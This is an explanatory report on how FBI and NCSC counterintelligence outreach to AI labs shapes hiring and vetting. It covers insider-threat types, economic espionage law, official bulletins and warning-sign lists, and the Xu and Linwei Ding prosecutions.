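# FBI counterintelligence outreach to AI labs and its influence on hiring and personnel

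## What is counterintelligence outreach, and why does it reach AI companies?

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and stopping spying, agent recruitment and theft by foreign intelligence services. Most of it happens out of sight, inside governments, but counterintelligence agencies also do public outreach. They brief executives, publish bulletins, meet corporate security teams and advise employers on how foreign services operate. When an agency warns a particular person or company that a foreign service may be targeting them, officials call it a defensive briefing. In the United States, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) do this outreach. Their audience now includes AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

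Outreach is advice, and labs may ignore it. But the danger it describes is often an employee, so labs that take the warning seriously will look harder at whom they hire and what information they let employees see. This raises the question of whether these warnings change who works at AI labs, and whether they should.

### The FBI and the NCSC

The FBI investigates foreign spying inside the United States, arrests suspects and brings its evidence to federal prosecutors. It has long played the principal role in American counterintelligence, according to Defence24's *Tulsi Gabbard, Kash Patel and the struggle to redesign US counterintelligence*. Its interest in warning people early goes back to 2002, after a run of espionage disasters, when some in Congress wanted to take the counterintelligence mission away from it. According to The Bulwark, a group of FBI spy hunters under Assistant Director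 David Szady stopped relying on the hunt for spies already inside government and business and turned to pre-emptive tactics.

The argument for outreach is that arrests come late. The House Intelligence Committee's *What They Are Saying* (2025) quotes, in support of reform, a commentator who argued that every high-profile arrest means counterintelligence failed to deter the recruitment and, for a time, failed to detect it. On that view, a briefing that makes an engineer wary of a flattering approach is worth more than a conviction five years later. But nobody can count the thefts a briefing prevented, so outreach is very hard to evaluate.

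The NCSC is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies, and it does not make arrests. According to ODNI's page about the centre, its main tasks are to write the National Counterintelligence Strategy, assess and rank foreign intelligence threats, and conduct "counterintelligence outreach, watch, and warning" for audiences that include the private sector. It also leads the executive branch's policy on personnel vetting, meaning checks on a person's background, contacts and finances to judge security risk. Those rules apply to the government's own trusted workforce and don't cover most employees of an AI lab. But the NCSC shapes the government's idea of a trustworthy employee, and it also warns companies about insiders.

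Two years of reorganisation have changed the NCSC's leadership and added to its work. By September 2025 its leadership had shrunk from six senior directors and assistant directors to one acting director, a former official said in Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025). The Senate then confirmed a permanent director, George Street, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Welcomes George W. Street* (2025). Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, abolished a separate unit that tracked foreign attempts to influence American opinion, and many of the unit's duties passed to the NCSC and the National Intelligence Council, Defense One (2026) reported.

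More cuts followed in June 2026 under an acting director, Bill Pulte. One source told CNN that the NCSC would be among the units hardest hit, according to Straight Arrow's *Trump's new intelligence chief starts purge of agency workforce*. The number of people the NCSC lost is not public. Pulte said about 30 percent of staff across ODNI were dismissed. CNN could not confirm that figure, and Lillis, Holmes and colleagues report in *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil* that many of the "fired" officials returned to their home agencies. Mike Casey, who once ran the NCSC, told them that ODNI was "sinking slowly beneath the waves", though he granted that parts of it had grown too big.

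Congress has considered moving in the opposite direction. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a title called the SECURE Act would have created a National Counterintelligence Center inside ODNI, whose director would "lead and direct all efforts of the Federal Government" on counterintelligence. The director could have ordered other intelligence agencies to carry out operations, required them to seek consent before operating, and read their investigative files. The director would also have run outreach to private companies and set procedures for watchlisting, screening and vetting. The FBI told Congress that it "strongly" opposed making ODNI the lead agency, according to Political Wire's *FBI Opposes Gabbard Role in Counterintelligence* (2025), which relayed New York Times reporting.

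The merger has not happened. Congress passed an intelligence act for the year as a division of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), and at the end of November 2026 ODNI's *Leadership* page still listed the NCSC under its old name, with Street in charge. The centre therefore survives as a coordinator. Officials told Defense One that only Congress can close it, though cuts could leave it with little capacity.

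The House and Senate bills for the following year differ again. The House version would strengthen the NCSC's information sharing with state and local governments, ExecutiveGov reported. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would deny the Director of National Intelligence any police, subpoena or law-enforcement powers. Lawmakers usually add all or part of such bills to the defence act at the end of the year, according to CyberScoop.

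Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August 2026, wants to return ODNI to its "traditional" coordinating functions, according to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026). But he also has AI duties, and in November he was about to become interim head of the White House cyber office, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Clayton, who sits above the NCSC, therefore deals with AI companies in more than one capacity.

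The FBI is itself short of counterintelligence staff. *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (Lucas, 2026) attributes the losses to President Trump and FBI Director Kash Patel prioritizing violent crime and immigration. Former agents say that counterintelligence specialists now rotate through immigration cases, according to a letter from Rep. Krishnamoorthi's office. Much of this testimony comes from people who have left the bureau or oppose the administration, and the size of the loss remains uncertain. If it is large, outreach may well become relatively more important, because a bulletin takes far fewer resources than an investigation and leaves the follow-up to the employer.

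### What an insider could take

An insider is someone with authorised access who uses it to harm the organisation. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a House subcommittee in 2025 that the government has "a critical national security interest" in protecting the trade secrets of leading AI companies. Her testimony, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assumes that their AI systems will soon affect the balance of power between states. A foreign intelligence service would have reason to be interested even if this took longer than she expects.

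The most obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that determines how the model behaves. Training is expensive, but anyone who copies the weights can run the model with enough suitable hardware. A thief who wants to build the next model would learn more from the training code and the engineers' know-how, including how they prepare data and keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. Some companies also design their own AI chips, and those designs would help a rival who cannot buy the best hardware. Research plans can also save a competitor a great deal of money by showing which ideas worked and which failed.

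These assets can leave a company in different ways. Weights are huge files, and moving them should leave traces on a well-monitored network. A research plan can be shared in conversation, and researchers who lawfully change jobs still remember it. As a result, theft is hardest to distinguish from an ordinary career move for some of the most useful knowledge. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on how labs should screen staff under export rules, also lists unreleased models and the procedures for testing them as sensitive assets. An employee who probes an unreleased model for weapons knowledge may draw out controlled information that nobody had stored in a file.

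A planted insider applies for the job on a foreign service's instructions, while a recruited insider joins in good faith and the service wins them over later. Foreign services look for recruits with money trouble or resentment. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, describes foreign officers searching LinkedIn, Reddit and other platforms for posts by disgruntled federal employees. It cites Ron Rockwell Hansen, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer who received more than $800,000 from China between 2013 and 2018 and said on an intercepted call that he hated President Trump. Hansen pleaded guilty in 2019 to attempting to pass defence information to China. His case concerned government secrets, but the same combination of money and resentment would work as well on an engineer.

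A coerced insider acts under threat, for example against relatives living under the foreign government's control. The Bulwark writes that Beijing began coercing "tens of thousands" of students, tourists and businesspeople into helping its intelligence collectors. That is a journalist's estimate, and American prosecutors have never brought nearly that many cases. A self-motivated insider has no handler, copies files to use at a new employer or start-up or to take revenge, and may look for a foreign buyer only afterwards, if at all.

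These differences determine what an employer's checks can achieve. Screening before hiring is most likely to catch a planted insider, who already has something to hide. It can do little about an employee who is recruited three years later. Knowing that someone has family abroad helps an employer judge their exposure to coercion, but hardly helps it judge whether they would spy out of greed. A crude hiring rule would also punish the people most exposed to coercion for being potential victims of a foreign government.

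### Theft and espionage under the law

The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created separate offences for stealing trade secrets for a foreign state and stealing them for anyone else. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. For either offence, prosecutors must show that the accused knowingly took, copied, passed on or received the secret without authorisation, or attempted or conspired to do so.

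For economic espionage, under section 1831 of title 18 of the US Code, prosecutors must also prove that the accused intended or knew that the act would benefit a foreign government, a "foreign instrumentality" or a foreign agent. The benefit can be non-economic, such as a strategic advantage, and prosecutors don't have to show that the foreign government received anything. The maximum prison term is 15 years. A company counts as a foreign instrumentality only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it. If an engineer takes files to a private start-up, the start-up does not meet that test merely because it is Chinese. The definition may change, as the Senate Intelligence Committee included a section on it in its 2026 bill.

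Section 1832 covers trade-secret theft whether or not a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors must prove that the accused intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the offense would injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The maximum prison sentence is ten years.

Anthony Levandowski's case shows how trade-secret theft differs from economic espionage. He was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project and downloaded thousands of project files before leaving in 2016 to found a company that Uber then bought. He pleaded guilty in 2020 to one count of trade-secret theft and received an 18-month sentence, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. He was an insider who took valuable AI-related work to a competitor, but no foreign state was involved.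 Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, another former Google engineer, with both offences, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

News reports and official speeches often call both crimes spying. A tally of stolen secrets at technology companies therefore overstates espionage if it counts people like Levandowski. A tally can also understate espionage, because prosecutors who suspect foreign involvement but cannot prove the accused's intent may bring the charge that is easier to prove.

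### Why hiring is the sore point

Warnings about foreign recruitment reach a workforce with strong foreign ties. As of July 2023, roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to CSET research cited in a Just Security article. The same article, drawing on the Global AI Talent Tracker from the think tank MacroPolo, reports that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS in 2024, earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

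MacroPolo's 2024 edition, which used papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, applied that second figure, 38 percent, only to top researchers already working at American institutions. This narrower group is more relevant to hiring. Just Security also states that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. This can hardly be true outside a selected elite, given how many researchers China's own universities and companies employ.

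None of these numbers describes the staff of a particular lab, because the companies do not publish such figures. The numbers also measure birthplace and education, which are poor guides to legal status. Under US export rules, a "foreign person" is someone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee. A researcher who grew up in Shanghai and became an American citizen ten years ago counts towards the 70 percent but is not a foreign person. People who are not legally foreign persons can still come under suspicion, as scientists learned during the China Initiative, the Justice Department's programme of China-related prosecutions from 2018 to 2022.

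Turning such people away also creates a security risk. Just Security argues that China is the main alternative destination for AI researchers and actively recruits them through state talent programmes, including some researchers with no previous ties to the country. A researcher whom an American lab rejects out of caution may take the same skills to a Chinese competitor. The article favours vetting employees in proportion to what they can access, and it identifies NSPM-11, a June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security, as an opportunity to do so. The memorandum directs defence, energy and intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies, and the forms of help it lists include "assisting with personnel vetting". The government could then help labs assess their employees as well as warn labs about them.

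## What do the FBI and the NCSC tell technology companies, and how?

Officials were warning technology companies about foreign spies, and leaving the companies to decide how to respond, long before anyone proposed that the government help vet AI researchers. They still do so through speeches, closed meetings, visits by local agents, membership networks and short written bulletins. Specific warnings reach far fewer people than general ones. Anyone can watch an FBI director describe Chinese theft, but a warning about one employee may go to a single security chief who is not free to repeat it.

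### Speeches and closed meetings

In October 2023 the domestic security chiefs of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, went to Stanford University to address Silicon Valley. It was their first public appearance together. They met technology executives and held an open discussion at the university's Hoover Institution. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said that no country threatened innovation more broadly than China. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, said Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. That figure may include people who only received a message and never replied.

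The chiefs also announced five principles for young technology companies: know the threats, then secure the business environment, products, partnerships and growth. Longer guidance for startups followed a year later, according to the NCSC's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups*. Officials reveal nothing classified on such occasions, and they mainly ask companies to take the threat seriously and report anything suspicious to the authorities.

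The FBI and the NCSC can be more specific in private. In 2018 and 2019 they and the Director of National Intelligence gave classified briefings on China to technology executives, investors and university leaders, the Financial Times reported at the time. Senators from both parties helped to arrange the briefings. Executives who hear classified details are not allowed to share them with colleagues who lack a clearance, so hiring managers may learn only that they should be careful about China, and not what to be careful about.

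Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives call that help "often one-sided", according to *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Companies would have reason to complain if they reported incidents and never learned what the investigators concluded.

### Local agents and membership networks

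Most companies' everyday contact is an agent or coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. Agents give talks to staff, hand out their phone numbers and encourage security teams to get in touch early. These conversations are mostly unclassified. The FBI wants companies to report suspicious approaches and, in some cases, suspicious employees. These reports give an investigative agency information about named people, who usually don't know they have been reported.

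Field agents also warn companies about threats in defensive briefings and may suggest precautions. If a warning rests on classified intelligence, the agent can share the conclusion but often not the evidence, which leaves the employer unable to judge how strong the evidence is. The employer may also misunderstand the warning. If it names an engineer whom a foreign service wants to recruit, a nervous manager may suspect the engineer of espionage, even though the engineer has done nothing wrong.

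The FBI reaches larger groups through two membership bodies. InfraGard is for people who work in critical infrastructure such as energy, banking and communications. They join as individuals after an FBI check, receive alerts and attend local meetings. The Domestic Security Alliance Council, which dates from 2005, brings the security chiefs of large companies together with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Both bodies mainly circulate unclassified material that officials would rather not publish, and in return ask members to share what they see.

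InfraGard's vetting process has also failed. In December 2022 a hacker offered contact details of more than 80,000 members for sale. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported that the hacker had applied under the name of a real chief executive at a financial company, and that the FBI had approved the application.

Companies with classified government contracts have a separate contact in the Pentagon, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). They must follow federal security rules, so its guidance carries more weight than advice. DCSA (2026) reported in January that foreign intelligence services increasingly use résumés and job solicitations to steal American technology, and also exploit requests for expert consultations. A lab with classified work would receive this warning as a contractor, but most of its researchers would fall outside the system because they don't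 hold clearances.

### What the bulletins ask for

Written bulletins are the easiest warnings to examine because they are public. The NCSC publishes *Safeguarding Our Future*, a series of short bulletins that each describe one foreign intelligence threat and some steps against it. Companies can ask to join the NCSC's mailing list, and trade associations also pass the material on. For example, when the NCSC, the FBI and DCSA published guidance in April 2025 on fake recruiters who target current and former federal employees, the American Hospital Association told its members about it in *Agencies issue guidance on navigating deceptive online recruitment*.

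As of September 2026, titles on the NCSC's list cover startups, universities, critical infrastructure, military expertise and sabotage, and one bulletin from March 2026 deals with electronic locks. None of the titles mentions AI. In 2023, the FBI, the NCSC and Air Force investigators issued a separate warning to the space industry, according to SecurityWeek's *US Gov Warns of Foreign Intelligence Cyberattacks Against US Space Industry*.

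A lab that looks for official advice will therefore mostly find guidance for startups. In July 2024 the NCSC and its partners warned that foreign adversaries may use investment to obtain a startup's sensitive data, and may work through American partners or intermediaries to avoid scrutiny, Executive Gov (2024) reported. The October 2024 package for emerging technology companies includes a quick-start guide, advice on travel and due diligence, and a booklet of invented scenarios. ODNI's *Scenarios and Mitigations* (2024), the booklet, explains why a foreign state might steal from a small company, for example to speed up its own technology development. This advice is sensible for a firm of twenty people that needs investors, but less useful to a company with thousands of employees and its own security department.

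The joint bulletin of 3 June 2026 is closer to the subject of hiring. It came from the FBI and its four Five Eyes counterparts and was the first of its kind, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. The agencies accuse China's military intelligence services of posing as recruiters for consultancies, think tanks and human-resources firms that claim to be based outside China. The FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets* sets out the method in stages:

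1. The recruiters advertise on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, and rank the résumés they receive by how likely each applicant is to have sensitive access.
2. If they hold an interview, they hold it online, conceal who they are and may ask about government contacts.
3. They ask for a trial report on a harmless-sounding topic such as China's foreign relations or international trade.
4. They say the client needs more privileged information, and usually move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app.
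5. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, often from the account of someone the recruit has never met.

The agencies aimed the warning mainly at government and military staff and anyone else who has "classified or privileged information". They describe advertisements for foreign-policy and defence analysts, and do not name AI researchers as targets. They ask people who recognise the pattern to contact their employer's security office, and say they are also "liaising with corporate security offices". ICIJ reported that the FBI shortened the warning to "Applicants beware!" on social media. Beijing has repeatedly rejected such accusations as "pure fabrication and malicious slander", according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026).

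An employee of any background can use this list, because every item on it describes what the recruiter does. The agencies say that identifying people involved has led to prosecutions, job losses and lost clearances, but they don't give a number for any of these. A prosecution may end in acquittal, and someone can lose a job or a clearance without a court examining the evidence.

By late October 2026, officials were giving more direct advice about hiring, in a bulletin that urged "thorough vetting". Employers could take that phrase to mean anything from confirming degrees and calling former managers to asking candidates about family in China.

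### Testing a list of warning signs

Officials also tell employers how to recognise insider threats among existing staff. The NCSC has written insider-threat guidance for critical infrastructure, which Defense Daily covered in *Foreign Actors Trying To Compromise U.S. Workers, ODNI Warns* when it came out. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps protect American networks, updated its own guide in September 2026, according to *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (Edwards, 2026). The FBI's older, shorter list appears in *The Insider Threat*, a brochure the bureau wrote for managers and security staff.

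Some of the FBI's signs describe conduct that could directly harm a company, but others apply to many honest people, particularly immigrants.

| Sign in the FBI's brochure | What it describes | How an honest employee could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes or copies proprietary material without need or permission | Conduct that access logs can confirm | Sends a file home to finish work, which breaks the rules whoever does it |
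| Seeks information unrelated to the job | Conduct, though it depends on the workplace | Reads another team's documents at a lab that encourages this |
| Works odd hours or logs in while on leave | Conduct, but very common among engineers | Visits family in Asia and joins meetings on California time |
| Has foreign contacts or travels abroad without reporting it | Ordinary life, unless a rule requires a report | Phones relatives every Sunday |
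| Makes short, unexplained trips abroad | Ordinary life | Visits a sick parent and keeps the reason private |
| Spends more than the household seems to earn | Personal circumstances | Sells shares in a successful AI company |
| Suffers a life crisis or career disappointment | Personal circumstances | Goes through a divorce or misses a promotion |

The warning sign about unreported foreign contacts makes most sense for people with security clearances, who must report many foreign contacts and trips and commit a breach if they don't. Most private employers have no such rule. If a manager at an ordinary company applies the sign anyway, an employee's calls to a grandmother in Shanghai all count as unreported foreign contacts.

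A single innocent event can also produce several of the signs. Suppose a researcher's father falls ill in China. She flies there twice at short notice, tells her manager only that it is a family matter, works remotely at odd hours and is visibly upset. She now shows four signs from the list. A colleague with no relatives abroad could go through the same crisis and show only one or two. Someone who only counts signs will therefore tend to rank immigrants as riskier, even without considering nationality. The FBI does warn in the brochure that most people who show such signs never commit a crime.

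Outreach material sometimes mixes background and conduct in the same story. The Cipher Brief's *An all of society approach to US counterintelligence*, which explains the NCSC's call for government, industry, universities and citizens to work together, describes an unnamed researcher at a large American company who resigned to help family in China. According to the article, monitoring then showed that she had been in regular contact with Chinese government agents and had been taking sensitive information. The story is an anecdote, not a conviction, but if it is accurate, her contact with agents and removal of data are strong grounds for concern. Her family is not, since people often leave jobs to care for relatives.

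The phrase "non-traditional collectors" has a similar effect. Counterintelligence officials use it for people who gather information for a foreign state without being professional spies, such as students, scientists or businesspeople. It appears in the title of the NCSC's April 2026 bulletin on protecting data and technology, and in the NCSC's *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), which lists unpublished results, laboratory procedures and "practical knowledge and technical expertise" among the things at risk. Non-traditional collectors do exist, but because the category can include anyone who might pass on know-how, a manager can't rule someone out by their job or training, which makes it tempting to judge them by where they come from.

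### What the case counts measure

Officials often support these warnings by citing FBI case counts. In July 2020 Wray told the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the FBI was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours, and that almost half of its nearly 5,000 active counterintelligence cases related to China. Around the time of the Stanford meeting in 2023, he said the FBI had about 2,000 active investigations into Chinese government efforts to steal information.

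One case every ten hours is about 876 a year. If the FBI kept opening cases at that rate and had 2,000 open at any time, the average case would stay open for a little over two years. This estimate is rough because Wray's 2020 figure covered all China-related counterintelligence cases, while his 2023 figure covered only those about stolen information. The two figures cannot show whether Chinese spying rose or fell in between.

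The investigation figures also don't measure the number of spies. Under the Attorney General's guidelines, the FBI can open a preliminary investigation based on an allegation or other information about a possible crime or threat to national security. To open a full investigation, it needs specific facts that point to such a crime or threat. Both standards are far below the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a conviction. Some cases end with charges, while others end because agents find an innocent explanation or not enough evidence. An investigation may also involve several people, some of whom may come up in other investigations.

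The number of open cases also depends on what the FBI chooses to look for. If it assigns more agents to China, it will open more China cases even if the amount of spying stays the same. Likewise, a fall in cases after recent staff cuts would not mean that companies had become safer.

Counts from outside the FBI can mislead in the same way. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an industry association whose members include intelligence contractors, cites a review of 865 cases of Chinese espionage, economic espionage and illegal technology exports. According to INSA's *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025), Chinese universities or professors were involved in more than 60 of them, or about 7 percent. The total includes illegal exports, which need not involve stolen secrets, so it isn't a count of insiders either.

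INSA cites the conviction of Harvard chemist Charles Lieber as an event that alerted universities to foreign influence and intellectual-property theft. The jury convicted Lieber of making false statements about his ties to China and of tax offences, but prosecutors never charged him with theft. INSA also recommends legal consequences, including the loss of a visa, for people "identified as" engaging in research theft. If officials could act on identification alone, a foreign researcher might have to leave the country without a trial.

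### Whether the agencies can keep up

Critics who think the government does too little testified to the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026, at a hearing on threats to the country 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". He blamed years of counterterrorism work, which drew resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the targets now include many more private companies.

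These witnesses know the field, but they gave assessments and did not present new cases of spying inside AI labs. Some of the accusations against China don't involve lab employees. The White House and leading AI companies accuse Chinese firms of distillation, which means covertly using an advanced American model's answers to improve their own models. A firm can do that through customer accounts, so vetting staff would not stop it.

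Recent executive orders direct the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect American quantum research from foreign spying. The White House has told national security agencies to help safeguard advanced AI, but it had not created an equivalent counterintelligence programme for AI by the time of the hearing, Defense One reported. INSA had complained of a similar gap a year earlier, saying that no single agency led the effort against insider theft outside classified work and suggesting that the FBI might be well suited to do so. INSA was mainly worried about universities and small businesses, and it acknowledged that large firms often have their own security staff.

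It isn't clear that the FBI has enough people for a bigger role. Lucas reported in October 2026 that counterintelligence squads were down to 50 to 60 percent of their strength, which the FBI denied. Marcus writes in *'Patel needs to wake up'* that the administration has reassigned thousands of agents to immigration cases. A letter from Rep. Krishnamoorthi's office cites current and former FBI employees who said that the loss of staff had caused "several critical investigations to stop". In March 2026 officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that many important national security posts still had skilled leaders, but that there was much less expertise below them.

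Some of these sources are anonymous, and the FBI has reason to deny a shortage, partly because foreign intelligence services would see any admission. Several independent accounts describe a loss of capacity, so some loss is likely, but the figure of 50 to 60 percent is much less certain. The FBI could settle the matter by publishing how many agents work on counterintelligence, but it has always been reluctant to do so.

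The administration also decided in 2025 to close ODNI's Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which officials described to Defense One as critical for sharing information about cyber threats between agencies and with other governments. Funding is a problem for companies too. ODNI's *Economic Espionage* says that counterintelligence is not a typical corporate function and that it uses money a company could spend on the growth its shareholders want.

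### What the public knows about briefings to AI labs

Neither the FBI nor the NCSC publishes a list of the AI labs it has briefed, and the public does not know how often they brief labs or whether officials have named particular employees. Officials talk about the threat so much that they have very likely briefed some labs. But outsiders cannot check whether a lab changed its hiring because of a briefing, a news story or its own experience.

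In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the company's technology from staff discussions. OpenAI's executives told employees but not the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, the New York Times reported in 2024. No law required them to report the breach, and the FBI's outreach had evidently not persuaded them to do so.

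In March 2025 Anthropic urged the White House to set up classified and unclassified channels between AI labs and intelligence agencies, and to speed up security clearances for people in the industry. The company presumably thought the existing channels were inadequate. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the defence, homeland security and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies to help leading developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. NSPM-11 followed in June 2026.

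The labs have meanwhile been hiring people who know how the government approaches counterintelligence. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence functions in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November, and that some companies pay former intelligence officers $500,000. Such people can call former colleagues and interpret vague bulletins more expertly. They also bring habits from agencies where everyone, unlike most AI researchers, holds a clearance and has agreed to report their foreign contacts.

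## What do known cases show about spying from inside AI companies?

As of early December 2026, no one stands convicted of spying on an American AI company for a foreign state. A former Google engineer was convicted of theft, and a former OpenAI engineer is awaiting trial on a bugging charge. The best-documented case of a foreign service recruiting an engineer comes from the aviation industry.

### How a Chinese officer recruited a jet-engine engineer

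Yanjun Xu was an officer in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security. For years he looked for experts at Western aviation companies and approached them under false names, using universities and scientific associations as cover. In March 2017 a contact at an aeronautics university in Nanjing invited an engineer from the American jet engine maker GE Aviation to give a lecture. The engineer worked on composite fan parts that GE's rivals had been unable to copy. He spoke in June, and his hosts paid his travel costs and a $3,500 fee. Xu met him there under an alias.

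The FBI learned of the trip and confronted the engineer that autumn. He agreed to cooperate, and agents then oversaw what he sent. Early in 2018 Xu asked for system specifications and details of the design process. After receiving a document that carried GE's confidentiality warning, he sent more technical questions and then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. He then proposed a meeting in Europe, where he hoped to copy the laptop's contents. Belgian police arrested him on 1 April 2018, and Belgium extradited him. In November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He was sentenced to 20 years in prison, but President Biden commuted the sentence in November 2024 as part of a prisoner exchange with China.

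The June 2026 bulletin on fake recruiters describes a very similar method, which also starts with a harmless topic and a modest payment. Xu's case is stronger evidence than a bulletin because a jury saw the messages and his lawyers could challenge them. The link to the state was also unusually easy to prove because Xu was an intelligence officer. But the FBI controlled the exchange from the autumn of 2017, so nobody knows how much the engineer would have handed over without its intervention.

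Xu also had help finding targets. Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, bought background reports on eight people for Chinese intelligence, and a jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Chinese agent. All eight were American citizens born in China or Taiwan, according to the FBI's complaint. Chinese intelligence evidently thought such people worth approaching, but that is not evidence of how many would have agreed. The GE engineer, who was also born in China, testified against Xu.

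### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, in 2019 to help develop the data centres where it trains AI models. In the spring of 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop. He then turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Over about a year he moved 1,255 documents, which the government estimated at 14,000 pages. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a lower figure of more than 2,000 pages, apparently because it counts only material containing trade secrets.

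Ding took designs for Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. He did not take model weights. The designs would mainly help a company that wanted to train its own models.

Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese firm, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure.

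According to the indictment, Google did not discover Ding's first uploads until 19 months after they began. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, the company noticed a new upload. He told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had kept no confidential material. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his access, reviewed his network activity and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on days when Ding was abroad. The FBI searched his home in January 2024 and arrested him in March.

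Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. The defence told jurors that prosecutors had no evidence Ding meant to use the documents for his startup or the Chinese government. His lawyer said that for months he "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation. A senior FBI official called it the "first-ever conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges".

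On 20 August, less than seven months after that conviction, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts but upheld the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

Chhabria had ruled before the trial that prosecutors did not need to show that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. They did need to prove Ding's state of mind when he committed the crime. He uploaded the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September to December 2023. At a hearing on the issue, Chhabria said he could hardly infer what Ding intended in April from what he did that autumn.

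Prosecutors answered that a reasonable jury could trace the plan back to May 2022. They also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his own computer and was already pursuing state-linked work. But they had not told the jury that this download was a separate theft, and the judge would not let them make that argument afterwards. It also helped Ding that nothing at trial indicated that his colleagues in China belonged to the government or that he meant to give officials the secrets. Chhabria wrote that the evidence merely suggested that by late 2023 Ding had "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

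In April 2025, the judge had already said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the espionage charges go to trial, so his later ruling was about the evidence.

Ding may have wanted to help the Chinese state despite the acquittal. The Justice Department says the trial evidence showed that he intended to help two state-controlled entities, one with a supercomputer and the other with custom chips. Some of the espionage counts might have survived if prosecutors had presented the December download differently. But if the outcome depended on how prosecutors argued the same facts, the case is weak evidence for claims about Chinese government spies inside AI labs.

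On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Anthony Levandowski received a longer sentence, 18 months, for taking self-driving files from Google, though no foreign state was involved in his case.

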